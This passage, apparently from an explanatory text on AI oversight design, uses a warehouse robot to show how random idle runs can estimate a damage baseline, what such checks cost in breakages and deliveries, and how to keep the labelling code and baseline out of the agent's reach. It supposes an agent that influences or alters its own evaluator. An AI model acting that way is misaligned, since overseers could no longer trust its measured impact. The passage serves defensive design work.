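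Random checks provide the missing baseline data, but the engineer has to run them where the agent goes. The simulator's prediction for aisle 37 implies that at least 27% of crates break there without the robot, while the true rate is 20%. An 80% chance of detecting this error at the 5% significance level requires about 300 idle runs in that aisle, or 15,000 in total if the engineer spreads them evenly over all 50 aisles. If the engineer instead cancels a random 10% of the trained robot's planned trips, collecting 300 idle runs takes 3,000 planned trips. The robot completes the other 2,700 and causes about 270 breakages before the check ends. Cancelling half of the trips would reduce this to about 30 breakages, but the warehouse would lose half of its deliveries during the check. The engineer has to repeat the checks after each round of training because the robot may go somewhere new.

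Finally, the designer can keep the agent from influencing the labeller by fixing the baseline and the default policy before training, storing the labelling code and its records where the agent can't change them, and learning the effects of inaction only from randomly chosen idle runs, not from nights the robot picked. But a fixed simulator goes out of date. If the warehouse buys a heavier forklift, the labeller will wrongly attribute the new forklift's damage to the robot until someone updates the baseline with new idle runs. A person has to approve each update so that the agent's behaviour doesn't shape it.
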